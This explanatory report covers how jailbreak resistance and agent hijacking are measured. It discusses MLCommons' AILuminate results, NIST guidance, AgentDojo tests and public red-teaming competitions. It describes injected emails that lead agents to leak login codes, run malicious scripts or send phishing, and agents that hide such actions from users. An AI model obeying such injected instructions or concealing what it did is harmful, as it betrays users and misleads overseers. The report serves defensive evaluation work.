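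Pérez-Acle notes that the theorems describe the worst case and do not give the probability that an agent will cause harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs and some built to defeat the gatekeeper, the hostile programs caused the difficulty, and the random ones typically did not. Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can aim for a checkable list that includes every program it is obliged to allow and none that it must refuse, instead of trying to judge every program. For example, a company could oblige its gatekeeper to allow only programs that use a few approved operations and stop within a minute. Other safe programs would then have to wait for a person to review them, or not run at all.

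## Measuring resistance to jailbreaks

Nobody can prove that a large chatbot will refuse every harmful request, so testers send it a sample of jailbreak prompts and count the harmful replies. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared benchmarks, publishes a test of this kind in its AILuminate series. NIST has written more general advice. Its draft AI 800-2 covers automated tests of language models, and its report AI 800-3 covers the statistics of such tests.

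### How the AILuminate test works

The jailbreak test builds on AILuminate's ordinary safety test, which covers twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime, hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe the latest version. It leaves out specialised advice on subjects such as medicine and law, where a model can pass by adding a disclaimer, because anyone who jailbreaks a model is ignoring disclaimers anyway. The test of the other eleven categories has four steps:

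1. Send the model 264 plain harmful requests, 24 for each category.
2. Rewrite the same requests using known jailbreak techniques, and send each version in a new conversation.
3. Have an automated grader, made up of several language models, judge every reply by the same rules.
4. Subtract the share of safe replies under attack from the share of safe replies to the plain requests. The difference is the "resilience gap".

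Plain requests provide a needed baseline because some models will answer them without a jailbreak. If a model gives unsafe replies to 20% of plain requests and 25% of requests with a jailbreak, its attack success rate is 25%, but the jailbreaks added only five percentage points.

The grader scores each reply from 0 to 2 on two scales. "Legitimization" is how far the reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" is how far it helps someone carry it out. A 2 on either scale makes the reply unsafe, so a reply that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it is unsafe. For privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts.

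The threat model is narrow. The attacker has only black-box access, sends one text prompt and can't react to the reply. The test doesn't cover images, long conversations or models that use tools.

### Results from version 1.0

MLCommons tested eight open models, three with up to 31 billion parameters and five that it classed as larger. It chose them by downloads, with at most one per developer in each size class. It left out closed models, partly because their terms of service may forbid such tests and because it could not control what happened to its prompts. The results therefore don't cover the strongest commercial chatbots.

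On average, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points.

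The gap also varied by hazard:

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The rate of unsafe replies had the most room to rise on requests the models usually refused. But the samples are small, and the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three unsafe replies out of 192. MLCommons also kept only requests that had drawn an unsafe reply from at least two of 12 models, favoured the ones that most models handled safely, and had two people pick the final 24 in each category. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often a model gives unsafe replies in ordinary use.

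The average also doesn't show how often the most effective attacks succeed. Role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time, while attacks that used encodings or small changes to the text succeeded 12.0–14.9% of the time. RobustBench counts an image as robust only if every attack on it fails, but AILuminate averages over attacks. If ten attacks each succeeded on a different tenth of the requests, the average success rate would be 10%, even though every request would be vulnerable to one of the attacks.

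Subtracting the rate of unsafe replies without an attack from the rate with it can also hide successes. If, across 100 prompts, an attack turns ten safe replies unsafe and eight unsafe replies safe, the difference is only two percentage points. A real attacker would gain the ten new harmful replies and could get the other eight by sending those prompts without the attack.

### What changed between versions

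*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced the resilience gap in version 0.5. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the 39 text models received a lower grade for jailbreak resistance than for ordinary safety, and six of them fell by two grades out of a possible five.

Version 0.7, from February 2026, included a method but no scores. It sorts attacks by how they work into eight categories and 17 more specific types, and assigns each attack to exactly one type. This makes it possible to check which kinds of attack a test covers. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) chose not to publish results in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* because they had not checked whether the grader was less reliable for some types of attack than for others.

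| | Version 0.5 (October 2025) | Version 1.0 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 39 text models and five that also take images, all anonymous | Eight text models, named |
| Plain requests for text models | 1,200 in 12 categories | 264 in 11 categories |
| Attacks | Publicly known, loosely grouped | 12, with at least one from each of the eight categories; results for 11 |
| Average gap for text models | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |

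Maple and colleagues point out that the models, requests, attacks and grader all changed, so the smaller gap doesn't show that models became safer. The average for the three smaller models is close to the old figure.

### Errors by the grader

MLCommons checked its grader against 859 replies that people had labelled. The grader passed 16.4% of the unsafe replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. MLCommons preferred false alarms to missed unsafe replies, but both rates are above its target.

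The grader can't have wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies across the whole benchmark. If it had, the measured unsafe rate would be at least 37.9%, even for models that never gave an unsafe reply, but the average under attack was only 18.65%. The labelled replies must therefore differ from the benchmark's replies in some way that affects the grader, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the scores.

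Jailbreaks produce odd replies, such as stories or coded text, which are harder to grade. Comparing results with and without an attack reliably shows which condition is worse only if the grader makes the same errors in both. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 4% of safe replies to plain requests and 12% of safe replies to jailbreaks. A model that never gave an unsafe reply would appear to give them eight percentage points more often under attack, slightly more than the average gap that MLCommons found.

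The human labels also have limits. Nine people labelled the same 40 replies and agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. They agreed less on enablement (0.63) and legitimization (0.54). Each of the other replies had only one labeller, and the labelled set omits two of the 12 attacks. Because of the grader's errors and the small number of requests, Maple and colleagues are withholding each model's results for individual hazards until they can give margins of error.

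### Refusals that count as success

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a jailbreak test. A developer could also train a model to reject any prompt that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. The model would then refuse attacked prompts more often than plain ones, which is one possible reason for the negative gaps.

Another possible reason is that some models couldn't decode the attack. A model that can't decode a request usually gives a harmless reply, which the test counts as resistance. A more capable successor might decode the request and answer it, so its score could get worse even if its safety training hadn't changed. The grader may also have failed to decode some harmful replies. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which of these explanations is right.

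Testers can detect excessive refusal by including harmless requests. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) includes such requests, and it combines four public tests with its own test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks. When an attack encodes a harmful question, testers could also encode a harmless question the same way. If the model can't answer the harmless question either, its failure to answer the harmful one is weak evidence of safety.

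### Attacks that go stale

Once an attack is public, a developer can train a model to refuse the attack's exact prompts, and the model's score will rise even if slightly different prompts still work. Old attacks also become less effective against new models for other reasons. Maple and colleagues found that some attacks no longer reached the success rates reported in the original papers, partly because those papers had tested older, weaker models.

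MLCommons keeps its jailbreak test's attacks, rewritten prompts and grader configuration secret, but gives authorised auditors access. The 264 plain requests still come from a public set, though MLCommons plans to switch to a private one. Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't repeat the test exactly or submit a stronger attack, as they can with RobustBench. MLCommons uses only attacks that others have already described, so even with secrecy, a good score shows resistance only to known methods.

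### When success rates can be compared

Two attack success rates can differ because the testers defined success differently. Maple and colleagues found three definitions in use: the model doesn't refuse, it makes a real attempt to answer, or its answer achieves the harmful goal. Suppose that out of 100 replies, 40 contain no refusal, 25 are real attempts and 10 achieve the harmful goal. The attack success rate is 40%, 25% or 10%, depending on the definition. The JailTrickBench benchmark checks partly for standard refusal phrases, while the StrongREJECT benchmark also scores how specific and convincing the answer is.

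Even with the same definition, two rates are comparable only if the tests used the same requests, attacks, attack settings, number of attempts and grader. Testers also need to say whether they tested the bare model or a product with extra filters. Comparisons between models within one version of AILuminate meet most of these conditions. The one known exception is Qwen 2.5 7B. MLCommons used it to help create one of the attacks and later found that it was also one of the models being tested, so its gap may be too large.

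Jailbreak success rates can change greatly with the length of the conversation. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with single prompts and with longer conversations. Its attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with single prompts and 24.68% of the time in longer conversations. The rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 percentage points for Nova Lite. A ranking based on single prompts could therefore be wrong for chatbots that people use in longer conversations.

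Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests models, including closed ones, with both single prompts and conversations, and reports the chance that a model is jailbroken within one attempt. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on requests about chemical weapons. These figures can be compared with each other, but comparing them with AILuminate's 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons would not show that closed models are safer than open ones, because the requests and attacks differ.

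A success rate also doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes or how much harm it could do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. FAR.AI found no broadly effective jailbreak for less than about $14,000 against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. These figures are more relevant to Vassilev's economic argument than a percentage is.

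The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a scale for how harmful a jailbreak is, similar to the severity scale for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale would rate a jailbreak by the abilities it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use.

### NIST's draft on automated tests

In January 2026, NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, released a draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary advice, mainly for technical staff who test models. It has three parts:

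- **Choosing.** Testers decide what they want to measure before they pick a benchmark. They then check whether it measures that, and whether the model may have seen the questions in training.
- **Running.** They design a procedure that allows fair comparisons, resembles real use and is affordable. They record the settings, including the number of trials per question, and look for bugs.
- **Reporting.** They calculate the uncertainty, share details of the test and claim only what the results support. NIST also describes releasing transcripts of the model's replies as an emerging practice.

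A company that followed this advice would report the model's version, whether its filters were on, the kinds of attack used, how many attempts succeeded, and the rule for judging success, rather than saying that its chatbot "resists jailbreaks".

The draft is mainly about measuring what models can do, although NIST notes that many of the practices also apply to robustness. To find the limit of a model's abilities, a tester adjusts the prompts to help it do well, but in a jailbreak test, the tester should put that effort into the attack.

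NIST took comments on the initial draft until 31 March but does not appear to have published a final version. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* still referred readers to that draft. NIST has since issued another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests.

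In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers asked NIST to treat reliability as a goal separate from accuracy. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They had repeated each task five times, and they wanted other testers to repeat tasks too and to vary the wording. Repetition would also be useful in jailbreak tests, because it can distinguish a chatbot that always fails on the same 10% of requests from one that fails unpredictably on 10% of attempts. Both have the same failure rate, but the first is easier to fix.

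In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups asked for explicit tests for discrimination and new benchmarks for fields such as housing, lending and employment. They also asked NIST to recommend human review and red teaming alongside automated tests in these fields. When the alliance tested models that recommended homes, people checking the raw data found errors that the automated scoring had missed.

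### How certain a success rate is

AI 800-3, published in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that a single score can represent. NIST's *New Report* defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalised accuracy as performance on the wider class of similar questions.

A model that gives unsafe replies to 29 of AILuminate's 264 plain requests has an unsafe rate of 11%. If it always gives the same reply to the same request, one run gives its exact rate on those requests, apart from grader error. If the requests are a random sample of a wider class, the estimated rate for that class has a 95% margin of error of about four points. GPT-OSS 120B's gap of 3.3 points is smaller than that, although using the same requests with and without an attack removes some of the uncertainty. MLCommons selected its requests instead of drawing them at random, so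 it is also unclear what wider class they represent.

NIST found pairs of models whose benchmark accuracy differed significantly but whose generalised accuracy did not. A buyer who chose between two such models by benchmark score might be relying on a difference that comes from which questions the benchmark included.

To estimate generalised accuracy more precisely, NIST suggests a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version, if p is the chance of a correct answer, then

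log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. NIST tried the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, none of which tests jailbreaks. The method usually gave narrower margins of error than simple averages, but it depends on more assumptions.

A simpler calculation is enough when no attack succeeds. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

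p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The upper bound assumes that the attempts are independent. If the tester tried ten requests 30 times each, and the model always responds to a given request in the same way, there are only ten independent results and the upper bound is 26%. If the grader misses 16.4% of successful attacks, the bound for 300 independent attempts also rises, from 1% to about 1.2%.

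However many attempts a tester makes, the resulting bound applies only to the kinds of attack they tried. If all 300 attempts were single prompts in English, the result gives no information about long conversations, other languages or techniques invented later.

The same calculation shows that the 264 plain requests are too few to confirm AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", which requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less. A model with no unsafe replies to them would qualify for that grade on ordinary safety, but the 95% upper bound on its unsafe rate would be 1.1%, about 11 times the limit.

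### What the international network left out

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK, Japan and Kenya. Until recently it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its July 2026 document builds on AI 800-2 and gives outside testers advice on automated tests. It excludes red-team testing and other tests of safeguards, even simple automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

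Some of its advice would still improve a jailbreak test. It recommends checking an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and using separate questions for adjusting a test and for reporting the result. It also tells testers to record whether a model's safeguards were on and any jailbreaks they used. But these jailbreaks are meant to measure what the model can do without its safeguards, so the document doesn't explain how to measure the safeguards themselves.

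The members describe the areas they excluded as important and may cover them later, and several already test safeguards themselves. For now, a testing company can follow the document in full without trying a single jailbreak, so a buyer should not treat its compliance as evidence of robustness. The document also doesn't define a successful jailbreak, so two institutes could follow it and still publish success rates that aren't comparable.

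## Measuring whether AI agents can be hijacked

Hijacking tests check what an agent does after reading an attacker's instructions, whereas jailbreak tests check what a chatbot writes. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) published the results of its initial hijacking tests in January 2025 in a blog post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which now carries the institute's later name, CAISI.

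### A test case in AgentDojo

The centre used AgentDojo, a free test environment from the university ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank, and gives the agent tools for acting in each of them. A typical test case has three parts:

1. **A user's task.** The user asks the agent to summarise the day's emails.
2. **An injected instruction.** One of the emails tells the agent to send the user's latest login code to a stranger.
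3. **A check.** When the agent has finished, a program looks for a message to the stranger containing the code.

If the program finds the message, the agent has been hijacked. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which this happens. Because the program checks for an action, the test usually doesn't need a language model as a grader, which avoids many of the grading errors that affect jailbreak tests.

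Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* explains that AgentDojo also measures usefulness. Suppose one agent completes the user's task in 80 of 100 attacked cases and obeys the attacker in 10, while another completes the task in 30 and obeys the attacker in 2. The second agent has the lower attack success rate, but possibly only because it stops working whenever an email looks suspicious. Unlike a chatbot, which can just refuse a jailbreak, an agent has to ignore the injected instruction and still use the rest of the email.

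US AISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and extending it. They added three kinds of injected task: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out the user's data in bulk, and writing personalised phishing emails. The agent frequently obeyed instructions of all three kinds. US AISI released its version as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, which works with the UK's Inspect.

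### Attacks designed for the model

The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack hijacked it in 11% of cases. Red teamers from US AISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then designed attacks for this model, and the strongest of those succeeded in 81% of cases.

The team developed its attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the office workspace and tested them on tasks it had set aside. Without that separation, the 81% might have come from attacks that worked only on the tasks they were written for. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, so a real attacker may not need detailed knowledge of an agent's environment.

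The model was the same in both tests. It resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor did, so a developer who used only those attacks could have concluded that hijacking was nearly solved. Similarly, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that published defences did far worse against adaptive attacks than in their original tests.

### Trying 25 times

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work when repeated. CAISI reports that the average success rate for five injected tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

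If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent resists 95% of individual hijacking attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 25 times has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁵).

With p = 57%, the formula gives almost exactly 100%, because the chance of 25 failures in a row is less than one in a billion. The measured figure was only 80%. Unequal difficulty can explain the difference, as these invented rates show:

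| Injected task | One attempt | 25 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| B | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| C | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| D | 10% | 93% |
| E | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 57% | 79% |

Repetition adds little to A, B and C, which were already likely to succeed, and nothing to E. Most of the attacker's gain comes from D. For a given average, unequal success rates always give a lower result than equal ones, because the formula's curve rises steeply at first and then flattens.

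The attempts may also have been less independent than the formula assumes. The centre repeated the same attacks, and a model that ignores a message once will often ignore it again. An attacker who rewrote the message after each failure might succeed more than 80% of the time.

A buyer can't use a single-attempt average to predict how often repeated attacks will succeed, so testers need to repeat the attacks and publish the results for each task. They also need to consider how many attempts a real attacker would get, since an attacker can easily send 25 emails but the user may notice them.

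### Why the type of harm matters

The five tasks behind the 57% average differed greatly in severity:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger;
- downloading and running a malicious script;
- sending a stranger a login code;
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet that day;
- emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

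The average gives each of these attacks the same weight. Suppose the harmless email attack succeeded 90% of the time and a developer reduced that rate to zero. The average would fall by 18 percentage points, to 39%, even though the agent would be no less likely to run malware or steal files.

CAISI found that the malicious script often succeeded. This makes it a priority, because a script running on the user's computer can enable many other attacks. Theft of the files succeeded much less often, but even a low rate is worrying when one success could mean a company loses its data. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately but doesn't provide a severity scale, so readers have to judge how much each harm matters.

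### The public competitions

A few red teamers can try only a limited range of ideas, so Gray Swan, the security company behind the Frontier Hazard Tracker, has run public competitions with government institutes and AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses another from late 2025.

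| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, with results for 37 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

UK AISI sponsored both competitions and coordinated the judging of the first with US AISI. Human experts from the two institutes decided appeals against the automated judges. CAISI helped with the method of analysis for the late 2025 competition and will use the attack data to improve its own tests, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

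The spring competition allowed two kinds of attack. In direct attacks, participants played malicious users of the agent. In indirect attacks, the kind that measures hijacking, they hid instructions in material the agent read. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, and indirect attacks 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an overall success rate of 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%. The difference probably arises because the published rate is calculated per user session, and one session can contain several attempts.

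All 22 models failed at least once on every behaviour the participants targeted. The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that were not among the original 22. One query was enough to make a model break its rules on 20–60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models. The attacks had all worked before, so the result shows what an attacker with a good collection could do, rather than what a beginner could.

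The late 2025 competition covered only hijacking and set attackers a harder goal. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply to the user. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

The concealment rule makes the agents look safer than they were, because a user who loses files is harmed even if the agent admits what it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final reply concealed the action, as the rule requires, in only about half of those.

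Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates average over beginners' failed experiments, and a more skilled attacker could exceed them. The rates are better evidence of how the models compare, since 130 to 160 people attacked most models and their ranking stayed largely stable throughout. More capable models were slightly more robust, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance.

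### How far attacks carry over to other models

After the second competition, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on the 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on robust models often worked on other models too. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. But none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, succeeded on Opus 4.5. The spring competition had produced the same pattern.

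An attacker can practise on a weak open model as often as they like without its developer noticing, but what they learn may not work on the most robust models. An attack that works on one of those robust models is more dangerous because it probably threatens many other products too. In one group of 63 nearly identical attacks, the same template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Many successful attacks, however, failed when the researchers reran them on the same model. Only 16% of the attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. That suggests real progress against known attacks, though nobody had designed these attacks for Gemini 3 Pro.

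### Comparisons of US and Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four US ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using the US frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

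CAISI also tested jailbreaks. With one common technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives similar figures for public jailbreaks, 95–100% compared with 5–12%. Small differences in grading are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

The hijacking result is harder to interpret because the announcement gives a ratio without the underlying rates. "12 times" could mean 12% against 1%, or 96% against 8%. A company deciding whether to use R1-0528 with a filter would need to know the actual rates.

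The US average also depends heavily on which US models are included. All four in CAISI's comparison came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose GPT and Claude families were notably robust in the late 2025 competition. The most vulnerable model in that competition was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worse than DeepSeek V3.1, a model CAISI also tested. The two tests used different attacks, so this result doesn't contradict CAISI's figures, but it does show that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its robustness.

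CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their downloadable weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service. This is a fair test for a company that would host the model itself, but DeepSeek's service might have performed differently because it may have extra protections.

The comparison also had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the result as proof that "American AI dominates". NIST's list of the centre's tasks covers the capabilities of both US and adversary systems, but mentions security vulnerabilities only in adversaries' systems. This gives the centre a reason to look harder for weaknesses in adversaries' systems, though it is not evidence that the measurements are wrong.

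A later CAISI comparison, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), had a more mixed result. The testers used a private hijacking test with four malicious tasks, and hid the instruction in an email, a calendar event or a document. For each model and each combination of task and hiding place, they chose the most effective of 31 public attacks on one set of cases, then measured its success on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

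CAISI then used an automated red-teaming system to develop attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of attack than the other open models but fewer than the closed US ones. This test is more informative because it accounts for attackers who adapt, but it covered only one malicious task and one hiding place for the attack, with five runs.

The US models kept their developers' system-level safeguards, such as filters, while CAISI added none to GLM-5.2 and the other open models. The report explains this difference by noting that each setup matches how people would use the model. The result can help a buyer choose between a US company's service and a model run on their own servers. It can't show whether US developers are better at training models to resist hijacking, because some of the difference may come from the safeguards. Testing every model with the same safeguards, or with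 none, would separate the effect of training from the effect of safeguards.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. However, it never refused during ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. Whoever hosts an open model can also remove its refusals, so resistance to jailbreaks offers little protection against a malicious host. Resistance to hijacking remains useful because the host is usually the victim of a hijacking.

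Such results go out of date quickly. Z.ai released a successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, just over five weeks after the date on CAISI's assessment, according to NIST's list of announcements.

### Results from late 2026

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists five more rounds of Gray Swan's hijacking competition between January and August 2026, after the one in late 2025. It also describes a three-week public contest on hijacking production agents, which Reflection is sponsoring with other developers. New rounds let participants attack current models with current methods, but the scenarios change too, so a drop in the attack success rate between rounds wouldn't prove that agents had become more robust.

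Models still differ widely in independent tests. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), from November, measured prompt injection in synthetic documents that models used to produce compliance paperwork. The models wrote documents rather than acting on a computer, so the task is related to agent hijacking but not the same.

| Model | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% |
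| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |

Claude Sonnet 5 is much newer than the other four models in the table, three of which are small open models, so the results are little help in comparing today's leading models. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 10.7% of the time on average. Attempts to override its instructions never succeeded, and attempts to extract data or suppress information succeeded 2% and 5% of the time, so some other type of attack must have worked considerably more often. The test also didn't check whether the models' ordinary output was correct, so it can't show whether a model that resisted attacks was still doing its job.

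### Thousands of successes from a few techniques

Developers often use an automated red team to find successful injections and then train the agent to resist them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that a large collection of successful injections may contain much less variety than its size suggests. Zorz (2026) brought this finding to a wider audience in November in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

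He and colleagues compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of the model on each collection and attacked them with three methods not used in the training.

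They did the same with Llama-8B, using two kinds of training. Supervised training teaches the agent to copy recorded good behaviour, while reinforcement learning rewards it for completing the user's task without obeying the attacker. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks were hijacked under the most successful of the three methods.

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
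|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. But two of those three differ by only one or two tasks, and even the third, 19 tasks against 11, could partly be chance. Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so attacks would probably succeed less often on ordinary tasks. The results show that finding more successful attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but they are weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

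The researchers say this is because an automated attacker finds one technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, and then keeps rewording it. Both attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in the text, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its own by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words.

To test this explanation, He and colleagues used a language model to describe the technique behind each successful injection, and combined the descriptions into a short list of basic techniques. Another model then rated how fully that list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, and they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. This score should keep rising if an attacker keeps discovering relevant techniques. For RL-Hammer, it levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and for PISmith it stalled or fell after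 the early rounds. This supports the explanation, though the score depends on language models judging what counts as the same technique.

PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives its automated attacker an extra reward for originality:

extra reward = success × (1 − score).

The reward is success (1 if the injection works, 0 if it doesn't) multiplied by 1 minus a score for how well techniques already on the list explain the injection. A working injection that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1, while one that scores 0.2 gets 0.8. A failed injection gets 0, so the attacker can't gain reward by writing nonsense.

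After training on PIPETTE's attacks, agents obeyed 0–10% of injections when attackers had about 250 attempts per task to rewrite them. He and colleagues ran these adaptive tests on three models and the same 40 tasks, so 10% means four hijacked tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 61.86% before training, so its robustness did not come from refusing tasks. PIPETTE also changes how the agent trains, so the better attacks may not account for all of the improvement.

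## From a UK code of practice to a European security standard

The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 began as a voluntary code that the UK government drafted in 2024. The standard requires companies that follow it to test their AI systems for security, but lets them choose which tests to use.

### The consultation

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the draft code on 15 May 2024 in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. It had 12 principles, based on guidelines that the National Cyber Security Centre had issued in November 2023 with its US counterpart and other agencies. DSIT proposed to finalise the code and then base a global standard on it. DSIT's *Letter to the Chair of the Communications and Digital Committee* (2024) gave the consultation's closing date as 10 July, but it stayed open until 9 August.

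DSIT had commissioned a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, and 47% of them had no security practices specific to AI. Another 13% were unsure. A separate risk assessment found 22 attacks on AI systems. Only a few were real incidents and the rest were demonstrations, so the case for a code rested mostly on evidence of what attackers could do.

According to the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), DSIT received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 72 organisations that gave a location, 54% were based in the UK and 26% in North America. The individuals were mainly security or IT professionals (44%) and academics (20%). Of the 116 people and organisations who answered the question about the two-step plan, 80% supported it and 11% opposed it. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

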